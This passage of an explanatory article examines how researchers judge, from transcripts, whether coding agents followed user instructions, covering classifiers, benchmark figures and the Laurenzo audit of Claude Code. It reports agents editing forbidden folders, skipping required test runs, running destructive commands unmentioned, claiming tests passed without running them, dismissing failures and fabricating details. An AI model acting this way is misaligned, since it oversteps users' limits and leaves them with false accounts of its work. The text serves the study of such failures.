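# Measuring whether AI agents followed user instructions from conversation transcripts

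## What a transcript records and what it means to follow an instruction

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools as well as writing replies. Most research on whether agents follow instructions concerns coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, which edit a software project's files, run commands, and save finished work as a commit (a snapshot in the project's version history). Users instruct these agents in ordinary language. The software around the agent usually stores a transcript of the session, and anyone who later wants to know how often the agent followed instructions has to work from that transcript. They have to infer the answer, because users and agents seldom say explicitly whether the agent followed an instruction.

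### The contents of a transcript

A transcript holds the user's messages, the agent's messages and the tool calls. A tool call is a logged action, with its arguments (which file to edit, which command to run) and its result. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 such records from open-source developers who had opted in to public logging. They contain more than 229,000 user messages and about 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine per user message. For about 6,600 sessions, the collection also includes the model's written reasoning.

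Researchers usually divide a session into exchanges, each made up of one user message and everything the agent says and does before the next user message. Baumann and colleagues call an exchange a turn.

In an invented session, a user writes: "Fix the failing date test. Don't touch the migrations folder, and run the full test suite before you commit." (Migrations are scripts that change the structure of a database, and the test suite is the project's full set of automated checks.) The agent edits the date code and runs only the date test, which passes. It then edits a file in the migrations folder, commits, and replies "Fixed and committed." The user's next message, which asks for a change to the README (the project's introductory document), ends the first exchange and begins a second.

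Much can happen around such a session that the transcript doesn't record. The user might notice the migration edit and undo it by hand in a text editor. Baumann and colleagues could detect such changes only because their logging tool links each session to the project's commits, which let them compare the agent's edits with what the user finally saved. Only 59.4% of the agents' code reached a commit, and the largest share of the rest was code that the user chose to leave out. The collection also lacks sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely, because the logging tool never publishes them. The mean success rating in the collection is 73.2 out of 100, and Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would drop to 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero.

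The transcript itself can also have gaps. It may name a file that the agent opened without including the file's contents, and it often includes only part of a long tool output. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes one way results can be lost. To save space, the software running the agent replaces old tool results with a short placeholder but keeps the tool's name and arguments. This changes the text that the model reads as it works, and whether the stored transcript loses the same material depends on what the software saves. If it does, the transcript would show that the agent ran the date test, but not that the test passed. Researchers also shorten transcripts. In *OctoBench*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) truncate long outputs before scoring, while trying to preserve whatever the scoring needs.

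*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much these gaps mislead. The study used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which the agent went wrong, then checked each claim against the conversation in a second pass, which rejected 13,778 of 29,896 claims. In 36% of the rejected claims, the agent was said not to have done something that it may have done outside the log. Another 13% came from sessions that stopped before the agent could finish, and 9% relied on facts about the project that were not in the evidence. These percentages describe the mistakes of one extraction procedure. A more careful reader might make fewer mistakes but still could not recover actions missing from the log.

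### Compliance, success, satisfaction and intention

Compliance means the agent did what an applicable instruction required and nothing it forbade. A deviation means the agent broke or ignored an applicable instruction. Both terms are narrower than a judgment of how well the agent did its job.

Completing a task is separate from following the instructions given with it. In the invented session the date test now passes, so by the usual standard of coding benchmarks the agent has succeeded. Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, measured both completion and compliance on 358 programming tasks to which they had attached explicit constraints. Their best system was Claude Opus 4.8 running in Cline, a program that supplies a model with coding tools. It completed 43.6% of the tasks and satisfied 70.1% of the individual constraints, but it passed every check on only 19.0% of tasks. Zhu and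 colleagues did not report how often a task was both complete and fully compliant, but the agent must have completed the task and failed at least one check in at least 24.6% of cases (43.6 minus 19.0). Compliance can also differ when completion rates are almost the same. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 37.7% of tasks in Cline and 37.4% in OpenCode, a similar program, but it passed every check on 9.2% of tasks in Cline and 12.3% in OpenCode.

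User satisfaction also does not establish compliance. The user who moves on to the README may be content, or may not have looked at the migrations folder. Users can also push back when the agent has not disobeyed any instruction. Baumann and colleagues classify user messages that push back against the agent's work, and their category of corrections includes messages in which the user supplies missing information that the agent had not yet been given.

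Intention is harder to separate from instruction. Tang and colleagues distinguish what developers explicitly ask for from what they actually want, and they exclude preferences and desires because chat logs cannot reliably show them. In one of their cases, a developer asked whether the agent could paginate a web page. The agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls, and the developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. They label this a misread intention, but a scorer who considers only the literal request might pass it because the developer never specified page buttons.

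To limit such arguments, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, scored an instruction only if it was explicit, actionable and observable. It had to be stated directly and not inferred from an example, describe a concrete behaviour, and be checkable from the files without guessing at the agent's reasoning. Whether an instruction is observable depends on the record. Voria and colleagues worked from commits, which do not show the commands an agent ran, so a rule about running the full test suite would fall outside their study. The same rule can be checked in a transcript that logs tool calls.

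### Kinds of instruction

Published taxonomies differ in detail. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses six main groups, and Zhu and colleagues use ten. Five types cover most of what matters for scoring, because each requires different evidence.

| Type | Example | What a scorer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Action to take | Fix the failing date test | The action and its result |
| Prohibition | Never delete a branch | Every action, to establish that none was a deletion |
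| Limit on scope | Don't touch the migrations folder | A full list of changed files |
| Required order | Run the full test suite before you commit | Both actions and their positions in the sequence |
| Style | Write method names in camelCase | The text of the new code |

The types overlap. "Don't touch the migrations folder" is worded as a prohibition, but it counts here as a scope instruction because it limits where the agent may work. Developers often combine several types in one sentence. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a request to change files in one folder only, reproduce the bug before fixing it, and add a test before reporting that the work is done.

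The overall compliance rate depends on the mix of instruction types. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a program, agents in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark satisfied 66.6% of constraints on scope, 50.1% of those on workflow (which include order) and 41.0% of those on output format and reporting. Zhu and colleagues suggest that cautious behaviour is often enough to satisfy a local prohibition. An agent that does nothing breaks no prohibitions, so a set of instructions that consists mostly of prohibitions will tend to inflate the rate. Results for style instructions are mixed. Wen and colleagues found near-perfect compliance with rules on file encoding but low compliance with naming conventions that had to hold across a whole project.

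Some instructions apply only under a condition. If the agent in the invented session had never committed, the rule about what to do before committing would not have applied. *Harness-IF* (2026) therefore allows each rule to be marked pass, fail or not applicable, and Ding and colleagues leave untriggered conditional rules out of the count. Scoring them as passes would inflate the pass rate.

### What to count

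In the invented session, the agent followed one instruction and broke two. It fixed the date test as instructed. It broke the instruction about the migrations folder, and would have done so even if the edit had helped the test pass. It also broke the instruction to run the full suite before committing, because it ran only a single test.

Even with those verdicts settled, the compliance rate depends on how the scorer counts. The agent followed one of the three instructions, or 33%, but the rate is zero if the scorer counts exchanges and requires the agent to follow everything in each one. A scorer who leaves out the main request because they consider it part of task success gets zero out of two. Another who splits the last instruction into "run the full suite" and "do it before committing" gets one out of four. If the agent then makes the README change correctly, the score under the original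 count rises to two of four instructions and one of two exchanges, while the session as a whole still fails.

Benchmarks show the same spread on a larger scale.

| Study | System | Single constraints satisfied | Every check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline | 70.1% | 19.0% of tasks |
| Wen and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 80.4% | 12.7% of exchanges |
| Wen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 8.7% of exchanges |
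| Ding and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% of tasks |

(Some of the researchers on the Wen study work at Zhipu AI, which makes GLM-5.2.)

Much of the gap between the last two columns arises because probabilities multiply. If an agent satisfies each constraint with probability *p*, and the constraints are independent, it satisfies all *n* of them with probability *p* to the power *n*. Exchanges in Wen and colleagues' benchmark have about 13 constraints on average. With *p* at 0.804, the formula gives roughly 6%. The measured rate is higher, at 12.7%, which is expected if failures cluster in the same exchanges and some exchanges have fewer constraints. With three constraints per exchange, the same agent would satisfy all of them about 52% of the time. A strict rate therefore depends heavily on the number of constraints per exchange, and two strict rates are hard to compare unless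 that number is similar.

Baumann and colleagues report that 87.5% of real sessions received a success rating of 50 or more out of 100, but that users pushed back in 45.7% of exchanges with Claude Code. These figures differ partly because one measures success and the other friction. The unit also matters, because a session with many exchanges can contain several corrections and still end with the work done.

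An average compliance rate across many instructions can describe few of them accurately. Voria and colleagues found that compliance split sharply between instructions that agents followed consistently and instructions that they never followed.

### Evidence and its errors

Reading 18,000 sessions by hand is impractical, so researchers label them automatically. Some search the messages for keywords or regular expressions (text patterns), and some look at how the user responds in the next message. Others check the tool calls and changed files, or have a second language model judge the session.

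Any procedure of this kind is a classifier, which can flag a deviation that did not happen or miss one that did. Researchers measure both kinds of error against human labels, the verdicts of people who have read the same material and settled their disagreements. Suppose human raters check 100 instructions and find 20 deviations, and a classifier flags 10.

| | Raters found a deviation | Raters found compliance |
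|---|---|---|
| Classifier flagged a deviation | 8 | 2 |
| Classifier flagged nothing | 12 | 78 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The classifier agrees with the raters on 86 of 100 instructions, but a program that flagged nothing would agree on 80. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The classifier's count would also put the deviation rate at 10%, compared with the raters' 20%, but researchers can correct this error once they know the precision and recall.

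The invented session contains two deviations. A program that compares changed files with forbidden folders would flag the migration edit but miss the skipped tests, so its precision would be one in one and its recall one in two. A program that treated "Fixed and committed" as proof of compliance would flag nothing. Its recall would be zero, and its precision would be undefined because there would be no flags to check.

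Recall usually takes more work to measure than precision. To estimate precision, Tang and colleagues had two annotators check 200 of the episodes their procedure had kept, and 93% were genuine. Estimating recall meant reading whole sessions to find episodes the procedure had missed. They did this for 30 sessions and rated completeness from 0 to 2, with an average of 1.77. They designed the procedure to favor precision, so some real episodes are probably missing from the 16,118 it kept.

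## Keyword and regex classifiers

Searching a transcript for particular words takes less compute than any other way of labeling it. A keyword classifier looks for fixed words such as "don't" or "done", while a regex classifier uses regular expressions, which can cover several spellings or word orders. For example, `\b(don't|never|avoid)\b` matches any of the three as a whole word, so it finds "avoid" but ignores "unavoidable". Both kinds of classifier give the same answer every time, need almost no compute even for thousands of sessions, and use rules that anyone can read, but they find only the wording that their author thought to list.

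### From patterns to a verdict

One set of patterns finds instructions in the user's message and sorts them by type. "Don't" and "never" mark a prohibition, "only" marks a constraint, "please" marks a request, and verbs such as "fix" or "update" mark an action. Another set searches the later messages for signs of what the agent did. "Fixed" or "done" in the agent's reply counts as a sign of compliance, "I told you not to" in the user's next message as a sign of deviation, and "do you mean" as a sign that the agent asked for clarification.

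A rule then turns these matches into one label for the exchange. A simple rule checks for any sign of deviation, then for a clarifying question, then for a sign of compliance, and labels the exchange by the first match. If nothing matches, the exchange is labeled ambiguous.

A program built this way would find the following in the invented session about the date test.

| Text | Match | What the program records | What happened |
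|---|---|---|---|
| "Fix the failing date test" | "fix" | Action | The agent fixed the test |
| "Don't touch the migrations folder" | "don't" | Prohibition | The agent edited a file there |
| "run the full test suite before you commit" | "run" | Action | The agent ran only the date test |
| "Fixed and committed" | "fixed" | Sign of compliance | True of the date test only |
| The request about the README | none | No sign of deviation | The user may not have looked |

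The program labels the exchange "complied". The agent's "Fixed" was true, but it covered only one of the three instructions. If the program applies that label to every instruction, it will record three as followed when the agent followed one. The program also captures only part of the test-suite instruction. It has a pattern that matches "run" but none for the required order, so it could not distinguish running the suite before the commit from running it afterward.

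The same rule can also label a followed instruction as a deviation. If the user had noticed the edit and written "I told you not to touch migrations", the program would have labelled the whole exchange a deviation, including the date test, which the agent did fix. Negation also causes errors, because "I haven't fixed the date test yet" contains the word "fixed". The program's author can add exceptions for "haven't fixed" and "couldn't get it fixed", but each exception covers only wording that somebody has already seen. The program can also miss an instruction entirely. Most developers would read "The date test is failing again" as a request to fix it, but none of the patterns above would match.

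### An analysis of 500 threads

An undated, unsigned web report, *agent compliance analysis*, applied this method to 500 of 4,656 available coding-agent sessions. Its patterns found explicit instructions in 414 of them (82.8%). The program sorted the instructions into nine types and searched for positive, negative or clarifying language to classify the outcome. It also counted tool calls, but the report's caveats indicate that an agent could follow an instruction using its tools and still not be labeled "complied" if nobody confirmed it in words.

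The program labelled 1,090 exchanges (16.0%) as complied and 726 (10.7%) as deviated. It found clarifying language in another 46 (0.7%), and the remaining 4,949 (72.7%) were ambiguous. The report concludes from these counts that the agent deviated in 40% of exchanges with a clear signal (726 of 1,816). That figure excludes the ambiguous exchanges.

It also depends on labels of uncertain quality. According to the report, a manual review of sample deviations suggests "moderate" accuracy, but the report gives no number. A review of deviations can measure precision but not recall, so it cannot show how many of the 1,090 "complied" exchanges resemble the invented session. The true figure would be 28% if three in ten deviation labels were wrong and every compliance label were right, and 52% if every deviation label were right and one in five compliance labels were wrong.

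The report lists two further weaknesses. The program looks at each exchange separately, so it can miss earlier instructions that still apply. Its patterns are also less likely to match instructions inside code blocks or technical text.

The report's breakdown by type looks more informative than the overall figure. The first three columns of the table below come from the report, including its examples of the wording where it gives any. The last two are recalculated from its counts. An instruction has a signal if the program labelled it complied or deviated.

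| Type and typical wording | Instructions | Reported compliance | Share with a signal | Deviation among those with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTION ("fix", "update") | 10,281 | 22.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% |
| PROHIBITION ("don't", "never") | 3,137 | 20.0% | 31.8% | 37.2% |
| DIRECTIVE | 2,773 | 19.8% | 32.9% | 39.8% |
| SUGGESTION ("should") | 2,092 | 35.3% | 45.7% | 22.7% |
| CONSTRAINT ("only") | 1,569 | 16.4% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
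| SIMPLIFICATION | 390 | 17.2% | 33.8% | 49.2% |
| REQUEST ("please") | 245 | 12.7% | 21.2% | 40.4% |
| STYLE (formatting) | 163 | 18.4% | 21.5% | 14.3% |
| OUTPUT_DIRECTIVE ("save to") | 12 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% |

The reported compliance rates are low because the report divides the number of instructions classified as followed by all instructions of that type, including the ambiguous ones. Each rate is therefore the share of instructions where the program found a signal, multiplied by the share of those signals that were positive. This gives 31.6% × 72.1% = 22.8% for ACTION and 21.2% × 59.6% = 12.7% for REQUEST. A type can score badly because agents and users say less about it.

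The table also appears to count some evidence several times. It covers 20,662 instructions, while the four outcomes add up to 6,811 exchanges, or about three instructions per exchange. The program labelled 4,645 instructions and 1,090 exchanges as complied, and 2,148 instructions and 726 exchanges as deviated. Judging by these totals, it probably gave each exchange one verdict and applied it to every instruction in that exchange, but the report does not describe this step.

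If the inference is right, the deviation rate for each type of instruction depends partly on the other types in the same message. A polite request that the agent carried out would count as a deviation whenever the same message contained a prohibition that the agent broke. The overall rate also depends on whether exchanges or instructions are counted. With the same labels, the agent deviated in 40% of exchanges with a signal but on 32% of instructions (2,148 of 6,793), because exchanges labelled complied contained more instructions, about 4.3 each compared with 3.0 in those labelled as deviations.

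### Whether the advice follows

The report first advises users to use direct verbs, because it finds that "fix X" outperforms "please fix X". It bases this on compliance rates of 22.8% for ACTION and 12.7% for REQUEST. If requests drew a signal as often as actions do, their compliance rate would be 18.9%, which would remove about six of the ten points in that gap.

Among instructions with a signal, the deviation rate is 40% for requests (21 of 52) and 28% for actions. Even if those 52 instructions were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the requests rate would run from about 28% to 54%, so its lower end would nearly reach the rate for actions. They are probably not independent, because several may have come from one exchange and shared its verdict.

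A larger sample would not solve the comparison's other problems. "Please fix X" contains both "please" and "fix", and the report does not explain whether such a sentence counts as a request, an action or both. The two groups also contain different instructions, and users may write "please" more often for certain kinds of task or after something has gone wrong. Testing whether the word itself matters would require varying it while keeping the task fixed.

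The advice to avoid negatives ("use A" instead of "don't use B") has no clear support either. If "use A" belongs under DIRECTIVE, a category the report does not define, the reported rates are almost identical, at 19.8% for directives and 20.0% for prohibitions. Among instructions with a signal, prohibitions do slightly better. If "use A" belongs under ACTION, prohibitions do worse, at 37% deviation against 28%. Even that difference is hard to interpret, because the patterns probably overstate how often agents break prohibitions. An agent that leaves a folder alone seldom mentions it, but a user who finds an unwanted edit there may well complain. The report suggests that agents lose track of prohibitions during long reasoning or find them at odds with being helpful, but the patterns did not measure either explanation.

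The report's remaining advice may be sensible for reasons other than the evidence it gives. It recommends checking where the agent saved a file, which takes little effort, but the 8.3% compliance rate behind this advice is one instruction out of twelve. Only two of the twelve had a signal, one of compliance and one of noncompliance. The report also recommends repeating constraints, but it doesn't compare repeated constraints with those stated once. Instructions with "should" scored high largely because 46% of them had a signal, the largest share of any type. Developers also use "should" to describe how software ought to behave, so the word doesn't reliably mark an instruction to the agent.

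### Mood words in Claude Code

Regexes can also search for signs of user frustration, as one in Claude Code appears to do. Developers found it in about 512,000 lines of code that Anthropic accidentally leaked on March 31, 2026. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the regex flags profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and appears to log that the user was negative. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, told the magazine that the signal does not change the model's responses. He described it as a product health metric, which would show whether frustration rises or falls between releases. He said Anthropic used a regex because it takes almost no computation, while running a language model on every prompt would be expensive at Claude Code's scale.

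A mood detector can track changes in frustration between releases without being accurate about individual users. If it catches a fifth of frustrated messages both before and after a release, a rise in its count still reflects a rise in frustration. But it would be a poor measure of whether the agent followed instructions. A user who calmly writes "You edited the migrations folder, so restore the old version" has reported a deviation without triggering the detector. Another user might trigger it by swearing at a slow internet connection while the agent does exactly what it was told.

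### The Laurenzo audit

The most widely reported use of phrase counts was in a complaint about Claude Code. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, filed it in Claude Code's public GitHub repository as issue 42796, "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, a vibecodehq blog post, dates the issue to April 2, 2026. TechRadar reported her remark that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

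The engineer benvanik (2026) published the report behind the issue, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which Claude wrote from the engineer's session logs. It covers 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and more than 18,000 user prompts from January 30 to April 1, 2026. It argues that Claude Code became markedly worse, and it splits much of the data at March 8. Its evidence comes from the user's vocabulary, phrases in the agent's messages, and the agent's tool calls.

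The vocabulary counts resemble the leaked frustration regex. The share of prompts with signs of frustration rose from 5.8% to 9.8%, and the ratio of positive to negative words fell from 4.4 to 3.0. The negative list includes "wrong" and "broken", which can describe code as easily as the agent's behaviour, so a prompt about a broken date test would count against the agent. Some of the most striking changes are also based on very few uses of a word. The report gives a 642% increase in the user's use of "simplest", which it takes as a sign that the user was objecting to lazy fixes. The rates and word totals imply roughly 4 uses in 318,515 words before March 8 and 18 in 203,906 words afterwards.

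The phrases in the agent's messages relate more directly to instructions. The engineer wrote a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs whenever the agent is about to end its turn. The script searches the agent's last message for several dozen phrases, such as "not caused by my", "known limitation" and "should I continue". If it finds one, it blocks the agent from stopping and sends it a correction. benvanik reports that the hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before that date.

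Some of these phrases indicate a violation with little inference. The project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, stated that sessions are unlimited and that the agent must not dismiss failures as pre-existing. If the agent asks "should I continue?" with half the work undone, the question itself breaks the rule. But the script does not check whether the work is done, and it cannot tell how the agent used a phrase. The pattern "existing bug" would match "I fixed the existing bug you described", and "getting long" would match a remark about the length of a function. The report does not estimate how many of the 173 matches were false.

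The comparison with the earlier period, which the report says had no violations, is even weaker. The engineer added each phrase to the list after an incident in which the agent had used it, so the list was fitted to the later period. The report doesn't say whether anyone ran the finished list over the older messages. Its totals also disagree. The counts by category add up to 149 and the counts by day add up to 176, even though the daily counts cover only some of the projects.

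The number of logged requests to the model also rose, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, partly because the engineer had begun running many more agents at once. A phrase list has more chances to match when there are more agent messages, so a rate per message would have been more informative than a rate per day.

Reads per edit, the report's best-known figure, avoids several of these problems because it is based on tool calls rather than wording. The agent read files 6.6 times for every edit from January 30 to February 12, and 2.0 times from March 8 to March 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. However, the early period has only 72 edits to such files, which at 6.2% implies about 1,160 edits in all, compared with about 14,900 in the later period. The mix of tasks may also have changed as the engineer took on more projects.

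Even if measured perfectly, a fall in reads per edit would only show a change in how the agent works. It would show a failure to follow instructions only if an instruction required the agent to read files before changing them. The report lists broken rules from CLAUDE.md, including a ban on abbreviated variable names, but doesn't give a rate for them.

### Anthropic's reply

The report linked the decline to a setting that hides the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team disputed this, saying that the setting changes only the display and not the reasoning. Locally stored transcripts omit the raw reasoning when the setting is on, and he suggested that Claude may have mistaken this omission for a lack of reasoning when it analysed those files.

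To allow for this, the report estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from a signature field in the logs, which had a correlation of 0.971 with reasoning length in 7,146 cases where both were visible. By that estimate, reasoning had shortened by about 67% in late February, before it disappeared from the transcripts. Cherny pointed to two changes in default settings that could have affected the estimate, but did not challenge it directly. From February 9 the model set the length of its own reasoning, and from March 3 the default effort level was medium. His reply did not address the phrase counts or the reads per edit.

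In a later comment about five transcripts from another complaint, bcherny wrote that the agent had produced no reasoning on the turns where it fabricated details. He confirmed from Anthropic's telemetry that those sessions had been set to high effort, so the default effort setting could not explain the fabrications.

By then the complaint had spread well beyond one team. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described users on X, GitHub and Reddit comparing anecdotes and benchmarks to work out what had changed. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three product changes: the lower default effort in early March, a bug introduced on March 26 that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and an instruction added on April 16 to keep replies short. The company said it had at first struggled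 to tell the reports from normal variation in user feedback, and that neither its own use of the product nor its tests had initially reproduced the problems.

This supports the general complaint more than the report's specific measurements. The audit ended on April 1, so it could have captured only the first change and a few days of the second. Most of the fall in reads per edit had happened earlier, with the weekly figure dropping from 21.8 in late January to 2.8 in the week of February 16. The model was allowed to choose its own reasoning length at about the right time, but the counts alone cannot establish that this caused the fall. They also don't measure how many instructions the agent disobeyed.

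### Where fixed wording works

The accuracy of a pattern depends heavily on whether people have a reason to use the same words each time, which makes users' corrections of an agent hard to detect. *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (Amyot, 2026) analyzes 317 substantive user messages from a software project that Amyot built with Claude Code over about ten weeks. A language model labelled each message after reading the messages around it, and Amyot reviewed a random sample of the labels. Of the 317 messages, 57 (18.0%) were labelled as correcting a mistake by the agent. A simple keyword classifier detected none of them.

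The same classifier reliably found requests to carry a change through to the project's other files, such as the README, the notebooks and the test counts. Those requests tend to name the things that need updating, so a keyword list can match them. A correction might read "the second branch still runs the wrong scenario" or "it should be the other way round", without naming anything a keyword list could match. Amyot calls correction "a semantic act, not a lexical one" and attributes the failure partly to this difference.

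Amyot's reference labels are imperfect because a model proposed them and one person checked only some. Amyot also notes that some of the 57 messages may reflect an unclear request rather than an error by the agent. Such labeling errors could change the 18% figure, but all 57 labels would have to be wrong for the classifier to be right in finding none. A different keyword list might do better. A classifier that misses all 57 could still agree with the labels on 82% of messages (260 of 317), so overall agreement would hide much of the problem.

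Patterns did much better on comments about pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers can review before a project accepts them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) sorts human-written comments into those that steer an AI agent, those that give commands to other automated tools, and ordinary human review. The researchers grouped the comments by their text, looked at the most common forms, and extended their patterns to cover the variants. Their program first looks for an agent's name together with a command, as in "@coderabbit fix lint failure", then for commands such as "/rebase" or "/azp run", and counts the rest as human review.

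Duma and colleagues checked the program's labels for 800 comments by hand and found 772 correct, an accuracy of 96.5%. For comments that steer an agent, precision was 94.5% and recall 95.0%. For commands to other tools, precision was 100% and recall 96.6%.

The task suits a regex unusually well. A tool that responds to "/rebase" may ignore "could you rebase this?", so people learn to type the exact command. An agent's name similarly shows whom a comment addresses in a discussion with several participants. Human review needs no pattern because it is the default category. The few errors occurred where comments lacked these clear markers, mostly between human review and comments steering an agent, since both can use ordinary imperatives.

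The researchers first tried to separate substantive feedback on the code from procedural remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), but the two overlapped in wording and human annotators often disagreed about them. The researchers then merged the categories, so the 96.5% figure is for a task easier than the original one.

The test sample was also more balanced than the real data, because it drew equally from the categories the program had assigned. In the study's main set, commands to other tools make up only 7.1% of human comments on the agents' pull requests. Reweighting the results to match that mix barely changes overall accuracy, which is about 96%, but lowers recall for those commands from 96.6% to roughly 86%. Human review is by far the largest category, so if even a small share of the comments labeled as review are actually commands, the program misses many commands.

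Researchers can also choose instructions that a short program can verify from the model's reply. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early example, a benchmark called IFEval. Its 25 types of instruction include a minimum number of words, a keyword that must appear a certain number of times, and a ban on commas. Nobody needs to confirm that the model complied, because the instructions concern the text of the reply, which the program can read.

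Some rules in real coding projects have the same form. The CLAUDE.md file behind the Laurenzo audit banned both temporal references such as "Phase 2" and abbreviated variable names such as "buf" and "cnt". A regex could find most of these if it were run on the lines of code the agent added rather than on the conversation.

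## Exchanges in which nobody says whether the instruction was followed

A classifier that reads only wording has little evidence to use when neither the user nor the agent comments on the result. In the 500-thread analysis, 4,949 of 6,811 exchanges matched no pattern for compliance, deviation or clarification. Some of these ambiguous exchanges probably did contain a comment in words that the patterns missed, just as the keyword classifier in Amyot's project missed 57 corrections. But often neither side comments, and the overall compliance rate then depends mostly on exchanges without any comment.

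### Why so little gets said

An agent does most of its work through tools, and the work is the same whether or not the agent describes it. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes checks that compare a coding agent's final message with the log of commands it ran. One count covers runs in which the agent claims that tests pass without having run any, runs a destructive command without mentioning it, or edits files and then says almost nothing. In the last case, a reader cannot tell from the message whether the agent complied, even if every edit was right.

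Users don't comment much either. *The Meta-Journey*, a page from the same project as the 500-thread analysis, classifies the user messages in all 4,656 threads. It counts 61% as neutral, 20% as questions, 12% as approval and 6% as steering the agent. A third of the threads have an unknown outcome. These shares are rough, since the project still needs to check its outcome labels manually. That check comes first in its list of gaps, *open questions*.

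Asking users directly is of limited help because they rarely answer. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 36,000 sessions with the coding agent OpenHands. The chat window asked users for a rating of one to five stars each time the agent stopped working, but they rated only about 5% of interactions.

People leave this unsaid partly because saying it takes effort. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that people in conversation try to minimise the work they do together, and that the effort each signal takes depends on the medium. Saying "okay" aloud takes almost no effort and can be timed so that it doesn't interrupt. Typing it takes more, so we would expect people to do it less often.

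Many exchanges also have no next user message because they are the last in their session. Tang and colleagues report a median of three user messages per session in the Cursor editor, five in Claude Code and one in Codex, so in at least half of the Codex sessions the user never sent a second message. Some of those users may have been satisfied, while others may have repaired the code by hand or given up. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-rated sessions in their collection and found that one of the most common failures was a user interrupting the agent and ending the session before it had delivered anything useful.

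### Moving on as a form of acceptance

Research on conversation offers a reason to treat some silence as evidence. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that speakers have not succeeded in telling or asking someone something until both sides believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. They call the process of reaching that shared belief grounding. Listeners can contribute to it in five ways, listed here roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

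1. They keep paying attention.
2. They start a relevant next contribution, such as answering a question.
3. They acknowledge what they heard, with "uh huh" or a nod.
4. They demonstrate their understanding, for instance by paraphrasing.
5. They repeat the words exactly.

The second kind matters most for transcripts. A person who gives a suitable answer has passed up the chance to ask for a repeat and has shown how they understood the question. In one of Clark and Schaefer's examples, someone asks for the horseradish and the other person passes it without speaking. People often don't explicitly acknowledge answers in ordinary talk either. In a study of recorded British conversations that Clark and Schaefer cite, questioners followed an answer with a remark such as "m" only 41% of the time.

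When a user says "fix the failing date test" and the agent edits the date code, the edit is evidence that the agent understood the request, just as passing the horseradish is when someone asks for it. If the user then moves on to the README, that suggests they saw no need to clear up a misunderstanding.

That is weaker than evidence of compliance, because grounding concerns understanding. An agent can understand "don't touch the migrations folder" correctly and still edit a file there. The developer may also never open that folder, whereas the person who asked for the horseradish can see it arrive. Compliance with prohibitions is even harder to judge, because obeying one produces no action for the user to accept.

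Clark and Schaefer also require the next contribution to be relevant. In one of their recorded conversations, a speaker asks for a pupil's name and the other person carries on describing the class, so nothing shows that the listener took in the question. A request about the README may suggest that the user was content with the date fix, but it has little bearing on the instruction to run the full test suite, so it is poor evidence of whether the agent followed that instruction.

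Acceptance is also provisional. Clark and Schaefer note that participants can tell only in retrospect when a question was successfully asked, because a later turn may reveal a misunderstanding. A user who finds the migration edit three exchanges later can object then, but a program that labels each exchange separately won't use that objection to correct its earlier label.

Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood as well as for objections, because relying on objections alone would often lead them to accept things with little justification. A scorer who treats the absence of complaints as compliance is using the weaker standard of objections alone.

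### Leaving because the job is done

Search engineers faced a similar problem with people who left without clicking on a result. They generally took this as a sign of failure until *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) pointed out that the results page might have answered the question, which the paper called good abandonment. For example, someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate on the results page and leave.

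Li and colleagues sampled 3,600 queries that Google users in the United States, Japan and China had followed with no click and no further search for 24 hours. The logs did not show what each person wanted or whether they found it, so the researchers had to judge this from the queries. They first asked whether an ideal results page could have met the need. This gave upper bounds on good abandonment, in which the results page itself meets the need, ranging from 19.0% of abandoned queries on Japanese PCs to 54.8% on American phones. They then checked the pages Google actually returned, which on average clearly or possibly met the need in 56% of the candidate cases on PCs and 70% on phones.

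A developer who asks an agent what a function does, reads the answer and closes the window is much like the person checking an exchange rate. The differences between phones and PCs are also a reason not to assume one success rate for all silent sessions. Quick questions and long editing jobs probably end in silence for different reasons.

The comparison with search fails when the agent changes files. A results page shows the searcher the answer, but an agent's changes may be spread over files that the developer hasn't opened, so the developer can leave satisfied even though the agent deviated from the instruction. Even in search, where less is hidden, Khabsa, Crook and colleagues still described predicting good abandonment as hard seven years later, in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (2016).

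### The range of possible rates

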